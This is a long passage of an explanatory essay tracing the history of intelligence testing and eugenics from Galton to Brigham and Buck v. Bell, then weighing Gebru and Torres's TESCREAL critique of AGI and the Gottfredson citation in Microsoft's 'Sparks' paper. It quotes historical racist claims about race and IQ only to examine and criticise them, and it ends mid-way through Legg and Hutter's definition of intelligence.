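# Does artificial general intelligence inherit eugenic ideas about intelligence? The critique and the replies

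## How did intelligence testing become tied to eugenics?

Several of the best-funded AI companies say their goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics argue that this goal and the idea of intelligence behind it descend from eugenics, the doctrine and practice of improving a human population by influencing who has children or which traits they inherit. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They traced the values behind much AGI work to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argued that that tradition's racism and ableism remain widespread in the AGI movement.

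AGI usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, but the field has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and other developers define it differently, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. All of these developers use the word "intelligence". *The Problem with Intelligence*, by the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020), notes that the word was marginal in English until the late nineteenth century and then spread alongside eugenics.

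### Galton's ranking without a test

Francis Galton, an English scientist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. He collected the family trees of eminent judges, statesmen, commanders, poets, scientists, oarsmen and wrestlers, and argued that because eminent men cluster in families, ability must be inherited as bodily features are. But families also share money, schooling and connections, and a family tree cannot separate the effects of these from heredity. On the book's first page, reprinted in Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton argued that since breeders can produce lasting strains of fast dogs and horses, "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce "a highly-gifted race of men".

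Near the end of *Hereditary Genius*, Galton compared races using the lettered classes into which he had sorted individuals by rarity. Class C held one man in 16, class D one in 64, and class F about one in 4,300. He assumed that the classes had the same spacing in every race, so he compared two races by estimating how far to shift one scale against the other. He put Africans about two grades below the English and the Athenians of the fifth century BC nearly two grades above the English, and he equated the two gaps.

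Galton's evidence was poor even by the standards of the day, and he had no test of any kind. In the chapter, which the online anthology Theories of Race reproduces, he conceded that the "social disabilities" of Black Americans ruled out a fair comparison of achievements, and said he would make do with "much rougher data". He relied on the rarity of figures like Toussaint Louverture, anecdotes about servants, his own impressions from travelling in Africa, and his claim that white travellers held their own when they met African chiefs.

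Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883, from a Greek word meaning "good in stock", and included race in its definition. The footnote introducing it, which Pearson also quotes, applies the term to every influence that gives "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the rest.

Galton thought that intelligence depended on sharp senses, and in the 1880s he set up a laboratory to measure ability by testing eyesight, hearing and the like. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell took up the method and coined the term "mental tests". According to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet's first paper on testing, by 1901 Cattell and his students had found no relation between such measures and academic grades, and psychologists largely dropped the approach.

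### From Binet's classroom scale to Terman's IQ

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Parisian schoolchildren who could not keep up. The commission wanted special classes for these children. To identify who needed them, Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, created the first intelligence test that resembled a modern one, with thirty short tasks in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner checks whether the child's eyes follow a lighted match. In the last, the child explains the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. A 1908 revision assigned each task to the age at which at least 75% of children passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old then had a "mental level" of eight.

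Binet was careful to limit his claims for the scale. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) explained that he and Simon would assess only a child's present state. They did not try to distinguish acquired from congenital deficits, and they left open whether a child could improve. He said the scale ranked children rather than measuring intelligence in the strict sense, and that a ranking was enough for practical purposes.

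Binet's views were not entirely modern, though. The same paper says that the scale tests "natural intelligence" as distinct from instruction, and Binet believed that he and Simon had disregarded acquired knowledge completely. Readers who already thought of intelligence as a fixed, inborn quantity could find encouragement in these claims.

In the United States, Henry Goddard, who ran a New Jersey school for the "feeble-minded" (the period's label for people judged mentally deficient), translated Binet's work in 1910. Four years later he wrote that no feeble-minded person should ever marry or have children, as the journalist David Owen (1984) recounts in *Inventing The SAT*. The American translators also changed "mental level" to "mental age", which, in Minton's view, implied a fixed sequence of development that Binet had not intended.

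In 1916, Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, published the Stanford-Binet, the version of Binet's test that lasted. He reported results as an intelligence quotient, or IQ, a term he took from the German psychologist William Stern. The original IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old scored 80. Modern tests instead compare a person's result with those of a reference population, whose average the test-makers set at 100, commonly with a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, someone who scores 115 has done better than roughly 84% of that population. The score shows only where a person ranks, so someone with an IQ of 120 does not have 20% more intelligence than someone with an IQ of 100.

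In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1916) wanted schools to test every failing pupil, fit the work to the child and stop holding bright children back. In the same chapter, he also predicted that tests would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's surveillance, and that this would end in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness".

Terman's remarks on race appear later in the book, after case notes on two Portuguese brothers with IQs of 77 and 78. He wrote that this level was very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families and that the cause seemed to be "racial", or at least in the family stock. In a passage Cave quotes, he then predicted that future experiments would uncover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". He recommended separate classes for such children and added that nobody could yet persuade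 society to stop them reproducing, though their birth rate was "a grave problem" from a eugenic point of view.

Lewis Terman held on to the idea for years. *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*, in Stanford Magazine, reproduces a circular he endorsed in 1922 that called for a movement "to stem the tide of threatened racial degeneracy". Ten years later, according to a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, he listed among his articles of faith that the major differences in scores between Black and white Americans "will never be fully accounted for on the environmental hypothesis".

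### The Army tests and Brigham's retraction

During the First World War, Robert Yerkes, then a psychologist at Harvard, got permission to test US Army recruits, and Terman and Goddard helped him write the tests. Cave puts the number of men tested at 1.75 million. Those who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures and mazes.

To answer the Alpha questions that Owen reprints, a recruit had to know that Crisco is a food product, that a Percheron is a horse, and what Brooklyn's National League baseball team was called. For the Beta mazes, an assistant demonstrated the task in pantomime at the front of a crowded barracks while orderlies walked around telling the men to hurry up. It is hard to see how a recent immigrant from Naples could have shown his native ability this way.

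Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped to give the tests, published *A Study of American Intelligence* in 1923. He borrowed the eugenicist Madison Grant's division of Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races, and ranked Nordics at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, as one would expect if the tests rewarded English and familiarity with American life. But Brigham concluded that each five-year wave of arrivals since 1902 had been less intelligent than the one before. He conceded that schooling affected the scores, and that nobody could say how much of the gap between northern and southern Black recruits came from it. He still called the superiority of the Nordic group "demonstrated", and urged selective immigration and an end to the "propagation of defective strains".

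The book drew immediate objections. Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University, warned in a 1924 review that such tests had in many cases "degenerated into funds for propaganda". Facing History and Ourselves reprints the passage in *Challenging Racist Assumptions*.

In 1930 Brigham retracted much of his study. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups and that the study was "without foundation". Cave treats this as an admission that the whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. Owen gives Brigham less credit, arguing that the retraction runs to two sentences, that the article discusses the foreign-born and never mentions Black Americans, and that Brigham faulted the tests without giving up the idea that races differ. Owen's reading fits the text better. Brigham withdrew his evidence, but it is harder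 to tell whether he changed his mind about racial differences.

By then Brigham had adapted Army Alpha into the SAT, the American college admissions test. Cave and Owen also disagree about his purpose. Cave says Brigham designed the test to keep the Ivy League mostly white. Owen thinks it "quite misleading" to say that he built it to keep out Black students and recent immigrants, because Brigham took their exclusion for granted.

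### Scores in immigration and sterilisation policy

Historians have often blamed Brigham for the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe, and Cave also counts his work among the causes of stricter laws. The direct evidence for this is weak. In 1983 Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed transcripts of the debates and hearings and concluded that test results "were surely not crucial" to Congress and were most likely immaterial. Herrnstein was not neutral, and later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book on IQ and class. But Owen, a harsh critic of Brigham, finds their argument persuasive. He thinks the legislators already believed what the psychologists were saying, and that the same bigotry motivated both groups.

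The link between testing and sterilisation is much firmer, although the tests arrived late there too. *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on eugenics in American medicine, records that Indiana passed the first state sterilisation law in 1907 and that Washington and California followed two years later. All three laws predate Goddard's translation of Binet. The tests supplied a criterion that looked objective. According to *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of Asian immigrants in California's programme, "feebleminded" was the most common diagnosis in the institutions that carried out sterilisations, and medical staff typically based it on a mental test score.

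Intelligence test scores also served as evidence in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman held in its State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office gave a deposition for the state, citing Stanford-Binet results that put Buck's mental age at nine and her mother's at seven years and eleven months. The Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* on 2 May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, counting Buck's daughter as the third generation, wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell*, sterilisations rose markedly across the country afterwards. Virginia repealed its law in 1974 and apologised to the victims in 2002, but the Court has never overturned the ruling.

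### What the g factor shows

This history doesn't settle whether the tests measure anything. The main statistical argument that they do starts from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the g factor (g for "general"), which the English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904.

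Suppose a large group of people takes three tests: vocabulary, number series and block puzzles. A correlation of 0 means that scores on two tests have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Here vocabulary and series correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and blocks at 0.48, series and blocks at 0.42. The simplest model treats each score, put on a standard scale, as the sum of two parts:

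score on a test = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

Each person has one value of g, which enters all three scores. The loading is a number saying how strongly a given test reflects g. If the specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. That gives three equations in three unknowns. For vocabulary, the square of the loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for series and 0.6 for blocks, and the products come out right:

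- 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test that g accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 36%.

The perfect fit is only weak evidence for the model, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations. With four tests, the model must reproduce six correlations with only four loadings, so it can fail. If it fits a large battery of tests, then one number summarises much of how people differ on them, but the fit doesn't explain why. A single underlying capacity could produce the pattern, but so could many small abilities that the tests draw on in overlapping sets, skills that strengthen one another as a child grows, or good schooling that raises every score together. The calculation also contains no information about genes or racial groups.

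### Measurement, heredity and ranking

It helps to separate three things that the early testers treated as one: measuring how individuals differ on mental tasks, claiming that people inherit those differences, and using those differences to rank races or decide who should have children.

The claim that intelligence can be measured does not entail that it is inherited, that differences between groups are genetic, or that the state should decide who has children. Binet built a working scale while declining to ask what caused a child's difficulties. Even strong evidence of heredity within a population would not explain a gap between two populations. In the standard illustration, two handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag are sown, one in rich soil and one in poor. The differences in height within each plot can be entirely genetic, while the difference between the plots is entirely due to the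 soil. And no correlation or heritability figure can establish whom a state should sterilise. That requires a judgement about whose children are worth having, which Holmes and Laughlin made themselves.

Cave, who criticises how people have used the concept of intelligence, accepts this when he writes that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". But the logical gap between the three positions does not excuse the founders, because Galton, Terman and, in 1923, Brigham held all of them. Galton ranked races some years before he had a laboratory for measuring people.

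## How do Gebru and Torres link AGI to eugenics, and does the link hold?

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after they started using the acronym in public. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements form one bundle with eugenic roots, and that the bundle is a large part of why companies are trying to build AGI.

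Gebru meant to write about eugenics from the start, and the acronym came later, she explains in a 2023 discussion with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She had asked Torres, a former longtermist who knew many of the people involved, to help her describe how eugenic thought influences the AGI movement. They kept getting stuck on the draft because each person they named needed a paragraph on their affiliations. Torres's example was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who had links to all seven movements. Torres proposed the acronym to save space. Gebru had expected the connection with eugenics to be roundabout, but while working on the paper she came to think it was direct.

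Torres goes through the movements, roughly in order of appearance, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarians expect a "singularity", often pictured as an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and want to help bring it about.
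- Modern cosmists hope to upload minds to computers, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists try to reason better. Their community grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.
- Longtermists hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

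### The argument in five steps

The human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or close to it, and all seven share members and funders.
3. The movements have kept the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists and their preoccupation with IQ.
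4. People in these movements drive and finance the race to build AGI.
5. The race produces systems with no defined scope, which nobody can test properly for safety and which harm marginalised groups most.

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good evidence of what prominent people believe and who paid whom, but not of how common a belief is among the thousands of people who work on AI. Gebru and Torres allow for this in a passage Jaiswal quotes, where they maintain that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them. They recommend that researchers stop trying to build an all-purpose system and work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

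### From Huxley to Goertzel

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton on, tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. They encouraged people with favoured traits to have more children (positive eugenics) and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any (negative eugenics). Second-wave eugenicists, who emerged in the late twentieth century, hope to alter individuals within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology.

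The main link between the waves is the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Torres's reconstruction, people like Huxley reasoned that if breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, there was no reason to stop at humans.

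Huxley's role is beyond dispute, but it's less clear how much the organised transhumanist movement of the 1990s owed to him. It began some three decades later and could have adopted the word without the doctrine. Torres also argues that the ideas themselves are similar. Philosophers call the enhancement of people by free choice "liberal eugenics", to distinguish it from the state programmes of the past, and Torres thinks that in practice it would restrict freedom too. Whether the label fits depends on the technology. Selecting embryos for intelligence meets the usual definition of eugenics because it influences which traits children inherit, but taking a drug to live to 150 does not.

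The link between transhumanism and AGI is the computer scientist Ben Goertzel. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, he popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 2007 book, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel also wrote "The Cosmist Manifesto", in which he predicts that "humans will merge with technology" and enter a new phase of evolution. Gebru read the book and the manifesto together and concluded that Goertzel wants AGI in order to create posthumans.

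That is a fair reading of Goertzel's hopes. But he promises an indefinite lifespan "to those who choose to leave biology behind", and the passages Torres quotes contain nothing about race, heredity or who should have children. They support the charge of transhumanism much better than the charge of eugenics. *TESCREAL*, a newer encyclopedia entry by Torres, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics, so the movement need not resemble eugenics even if it partly descends from it.

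Even if the whole history Gebru and Torres trace is right, concluding from it that AGI is a bad goal would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin alone. Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Pearson, another eugenicist, worked out the formula that most researchers still use, but an epidemiologist who correlates smoking with lung cancer is not practising eugenics. Gebru's institute, DAIR, knows this history well. Its web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics.

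Defenders can also trace the critics' ideas to earlier sources. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarian beliefs to theological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century. That history may also be accurate, but it wouldn't affect whether their claims are true.

An idea's ancestry counts as evidence when a critic can show that people still rely on the old assumption. To show this, the critic names the assumption, finds a current text or practice that relies on it, and asks what would change if people dropped it. The early eugenicists assumed that intelligence is a largely inborn quantity, that people can be ranked by it, and that those who rank low should have fewer children. Huxley's career is a good reason to look for these assumptions among transhumanists and AI developers, but it doesn't show that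 they hold them.

### One movement or seven?

The results of the search depend on who belongs to the bundle. Torres and Gebru have good evidence that its movements overlap. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the same few people appear as speakers, founders and donors in different movements. Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, in which several towns have grown together until nobody can find the borders.

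The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks that Torres mistakes shared assumptions for a shared ideology. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both assume that machines can match human minds and that AI will shape the future. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who would seem alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. Brennan grants that the acronym is useful for pointing out such assumptions to outsiders, but finds it misleading when Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

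Part of the problem is that Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two different ways in the Truthdig article. Early on, it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A longtermist who gives to effective altruist charities but dislikes the idea of posthumans meets only the second definition.

Torres replied in Religion News Service that the factions are quarrelling relatives who "share most everything else". In Torres's view, they disagree about timing and danger but share the goal of a civilisation that spreads through space. Brennan answered in the same article that Andreessen expects something on the scale of the internet, whereas many AI safety advocates expect either extinction or immortality. Brennan also admitted that effective altruists often dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar. That concession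 supports Torres's claim that the factions are similar, but it doesn't settle anything about eugenics, which Brennan doesn't discuss in the essay.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, now a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the concept more harshly in 2023, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They returned to the subject in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because Gebru and Torres point to published writings, shared offices and known donations, and their account doesn't require a secret plot. The complaint about incompatible tenets is better. Hughes and Sennesh want a left-wing futurism, and a socialist who favours human enhancement has little in common politically with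 Andreessen.

### Attitudes to race and IQ

The evidence that eugenic attitudes survive is strongest for a few individuals, above all Bostrom. In a 1990s email to the Extropians' mailing list, he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres, who found the email, reports that Bostrom apologised for the slur without taking back the claim. But in his public apology of January 2023, Bostrom repudiated the entire email and said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it. He also denied supporting eugenics in the common sense of the term, but left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise.

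Torres also quotes a 2002 paper by Bostrom on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Bostrom wrote that in some places more intellectually accomplished people seemed to have fewer children, and that over a long period this might produce a "less brainy but more fertile species". Terman and Brigham had the same worry. Torres's quotation omits the rest of the passage, where Bostrom said that IQ scores had risen sharply over the century and that human evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. He also expected parents to be able to choose greater intelligence for their children through genetic engineering. So he dismissed the first-wave fear but looked forward to what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics.

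Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve* with Herrnstein. Torres calls Murray a racist, a description Murray rejects. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres doesn't name the longtermists or quote what they cited. Murray has also written a good deal about welfare and class, so it is hard to judge how much the citations support the link to eugenics without seeing the passages.

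A more telling example comes from Torres, who says a former effective altruist wrote in Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. Members reportedly also gained points for working on AGI safety and lost them for working on global poverty. If the report is right, the system clearly relied on an old assumption that a mental test score can help determine how much a person matters, although it did not involve race or reproduction.

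Gebru and Torres call such attitudes "widespread", but the evidence doesn't establish that. Torres describes an earlier article as a catalogue of some of the more shocking examples. A collection of the worst quotations can prove that the attitudes exist and that influential people have held them. Showing that they are common, or more common than among lawyers or bankers, would require something like a survey with a comparison group.

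### Who started the race, and who pays for it

The case that the movements influenced the leading AI companies is much stronger. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel helped to start OpenAI. Religion News Service reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to found OpenAI. Altman has also predicted that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic with money from backers in that movement. Gebru said in 2023 that most of Anthropic's funding had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist.

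DAIR lists a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a TESCREAL donation. But the institute pushes for strict safety rules, and in 2023 it called on laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, so it's odd to count the gift as financing a race to build AGI. Gebru replies that utopia and apocalypse are two sides of the same coin, and that people who warn of a dangerous AGI tend to go on to build their own. Musk did follow this pattern, as he signed the call for a pause and announced a rival AI company within months. The founding of Anthropic arguably fits it too, but Yudkowsky doesn't, because he wants everyone to stop building AGI.

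Profit could also explain much of the spending on AGI, since a company with no interest in posthumans would still have reason to pay for a machine that can do most office work. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but argues that the ideologies are equally important. That may well be true for the founders.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects to the history. He told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's past that don't fit its story. Torres answered that what counts as polemic depends on the reader, that the movement's racism and power give people good reason to be upset, and that the concept is new and increasingly used. This reply doesn't address the omitted strands, and the historical record supports Lazar. The field's founding proposals in the 1950s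 already aimed to build a general machine intelligence, as IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a mundane reason why the newer term "AGI" caught on. After projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, some researchers felt that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, and wanted to return to the original goal.

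Gebru had come closer to an answer three years earlier. She said that AI had always had eugenicist undertones, going back to John McCarthy and others who coined the field's name, though she had seen no direct link until she read Goertzel. She also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the deep learning methods behind today's systems, had not belonged to the bundle, and that two groups merged when DeepMind and OpenAI hired deep learning researchers. Her account is more plausible than the one in Torres's encyclopedia entry, where the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The movements help to explain why particular people founded particular companies, but they explain much less about why researchers wanted general machines.

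### Can anyone test a system without a defined scope?

The final step of the argument is about engineering. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres contrast systems built for specific applications with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They also argue that these systems consume huge resources and that developers train them on more data than anyone can document.

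When a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, its purpose determines which patients the tester should sample, what counts as an error and how many errors are tolerable. If the program makes no dangerous mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen scans, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000. That inference works only because the scans resemble those the program will process in the hospital. A general chatbot may get questions about tax, suicide, chemistry and homework. Nobody can draw a random sample from uses that people have yet to think of, so 3,000 answers without a dangerous mistake are little evidence of how it will handle the next kind of question.

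As of 2026, companies sell general-purpose systems that they evaluate before release, yet serious failures still occur afterwards. The evaluations refute the strongest form of the claim that such systems cannot be appropriately tested. Even when a system has no specific purpose, testers can measure how often it gives, for example, usable instructions for making a weapon. A hospital can also restrict a general model to summarising discharge letters and test it for that alone. But testers cannot certify a general-purpose system as safe for every possible use, and the continuing failures are consistent with that limit. If "appropriately tested" means certified safe for every use, Gebru and Torres are right.

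Narrow systems are easier to test, but they can still do harm. Gebru herself mentions people falsely accused of crimes because face recognition software misidentified them, and matching faces is a very well-defined task. The difficulty of testing general systems also does not depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics.

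## What did Microsoft's paper quote, and do other definitions of AGI rest on IQ research?

The history of the movements doesn't settle whether the concept of AGI itself borrows from IQ research. Critics' favorite evidence that it does is a reference in a March 2023 paper by a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck. Bubeck's team argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, showed the first "sparks" of AGI. The team took its definition of intelligence from a statement that defended research on race and IQ.

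### The 1994 statement

The source was Linda Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, 25 numbered conclusions that the Wall Street Journal printed on 13 December 1994. Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, wrote it during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*. In that book, Herrnstein and Murray argued that IQ is a better predictor of how people fare in life than their parents' social position, and that the gaps in average IQ between racial groups may be partly genetic. Gottfredson thought the book's critics were spreading falsehoods about her field, and offered the Journal an essay. The features editor turned it down but said he would consider a short statement with 10 to 15 expert signatures if it came within two weeks.

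The definition, the first of the 25 points, describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes, among other things, reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, grasping complicated ideas, learning fast and learning from experience. In the second point, Gottfredson asserts that intelligence tests measure intelligence, "so defined", and do it well. In the eighth, she puts the average IQ of white Americans at roughly 100 and that of Black Americans at roughly 85, with Hispanic groups about midway between.

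Gottfredson wrote that nobody had a definitive answer to why the averages differ, and that it was wrong to assume that whatever makes individuals differ must also make groups differ. She said most experts believed that the environment was important "but that genetics could be involved too". She ended with a disclaimer that the findings "neither dictate nor preclude any particular social policy", because research cannot set a society's goals, whereas Terman and Brigham had drawn policy conclusions directly from test scores.

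People who cite the statement tend to mention its 52 signatories. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign and failed to reach 31 in time. Of the 100 who answered, 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven of those who declined ticked the box for believing that the statement did not represent the mainstream, while 11 said they didn't know and 30 had other reasons. By her count, 14 of those who declined seemed to agree with the content but disliked the format or feared trouble, and four rejected the concept of general intelligence. These figures don't suggest that the field was evenly divided, but they aren't a poll of it either, since Gottfredson chose the names herself, partly from the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*, and the invitees couldn't change the text.

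Joseph Graves and Amanda Johnson criticised the statement in the *Journal of Negro Education* in 1995, writing that none of the signatories' ideas had any relation to legitimate scientific inference. That is too sweeping, because some of the 25 points are hardly in dispute, such as the point that every racial group has members at every IQ level. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who had refused to sign, made narrower objections. He counted only ten measurement experts among the 52 signatories, and complained that the statement called the tests unbiased without allowing for unequal schooling. The Southern Poverty Law Center later reported that at least 20 signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which it regards as a white supremacist organisation.

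The statement's claims about race have aged badly. Gottfredson left open the possibility of a genetic explanation for the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans, and saw no persuasive evidence that the gap was narrowing. A 2017 editorial in *Nature* said that the gap was closing and that it was false to attribute it to genes.

### How the reference came and went

Most information about the incident comes from the two people who objected, the linguist Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, DAIR. Hanna and Bender (2023) criticized the Sparks paper in detail in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a podcast episode of 7 April, within weeks of the paper's appearance. Their show notes link to a reprint of Gottfredson's statement as the paper's source for its definition of intelligence.

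The fullest account is in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con*. They write that they told Bubeck about the statement's context and contents, and they give him credit because he and his co-authors then quickly removed both the citation and the definition. In another podcast, Hanna and Bender (2025) recalled that Bender had first pointed out the problem on social media. Bender also supposed that the Microsoft team had never read the second page. Her guess is plausible, because the reprint has the definition on its first page and the racial averages on its second, and people who hadn't known about the averages would be likely to remove the citation quickly.

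Gebru and Torres base their argument on movements, their members and their funders, so it doesn't depend on this episode. Bender and Hanna use the episode to make a more ambitious claim about the concept of intelligence itself.

### What the quotation proves

Bender and Hanna infer that Bubeck's team "had no other source to cite" for a definition, and that discussions of intelligence are "race science all the way down". The first claim is wrong. Gignac and Szodorai note in *Defining intelligence* (2024) that a 1986 survey of two dozen experts on intelligence produced two dozen definitions. Computer scientists had also published many of their own before 2023.

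The sentence that Microsoft quoted mentions neither race nor heredity. Someone could accept it and still think IQ tests worthless, because the claim that tests measure these abilities comes in the next point. The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai dislike the definition because it lists examples of intelligence without explaining what unites them. They also note that experts' definitions generally resemble what lay people already mean by "intelligence". Most people would come up with these abilities unprompted, so a definition that lists them is weak evidence of anyone's influence.

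Bender and Hanna also misread one of the statement's claims about individuals as a claim about race. They quote Gottfredson's claim that genes matter more than environment for IQ differences "among individuals", and then refer to "these claims about the inherent hierarchies of racial intelligence". Eight points later, Gottfredson warned against applying such findings to groups. They would have done better to quote that later point, because she also left room there for a genetic explanation of racial gaps.

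Their complaint is much stronger when it concerns the citation. A paper that takes its definition from 52 experts relies on their authority and encourages readers to treat a statement written for a dispute about race as a neutral reference. Outside AI, Gignac and Szodorai quote the same definition a year after the Sparks episode, attributing it to 52 professors with expertise in intelligence but leaving out what the professors were responding to. A student who looks up the reference will find the average IQs of racial groups a page after the definition, apparently with the field's endorsement, so Bubeck's team was right to remove it.

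The removal also shows how little the paper's argument depended on the definition. The Sparks paper argued that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and this argument is no stronger or weaker without Gottfredson's definition. Bender and Hanna object that the revised paper has no well-sourced account of what general intelligence consists of. This is a fair criticism, but it shows that the paper's concept of intelligence is vague, not that it is eugenic.

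### Definitions that make no use of IQ

One citation in one paper can't settle what AGI means elsewhere, so it helps to use the same test on several definitions. The test is whether a computer scientist could still write the definition down and apply it if Spearman, Terman and their successors had never given anyone a mental test. If so, the definition doesn't rest on IQ research, even if it cites some.

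Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave one of the best-known definitions in 2007. In the wording that Gignac and Szodorai quote, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also put this into a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

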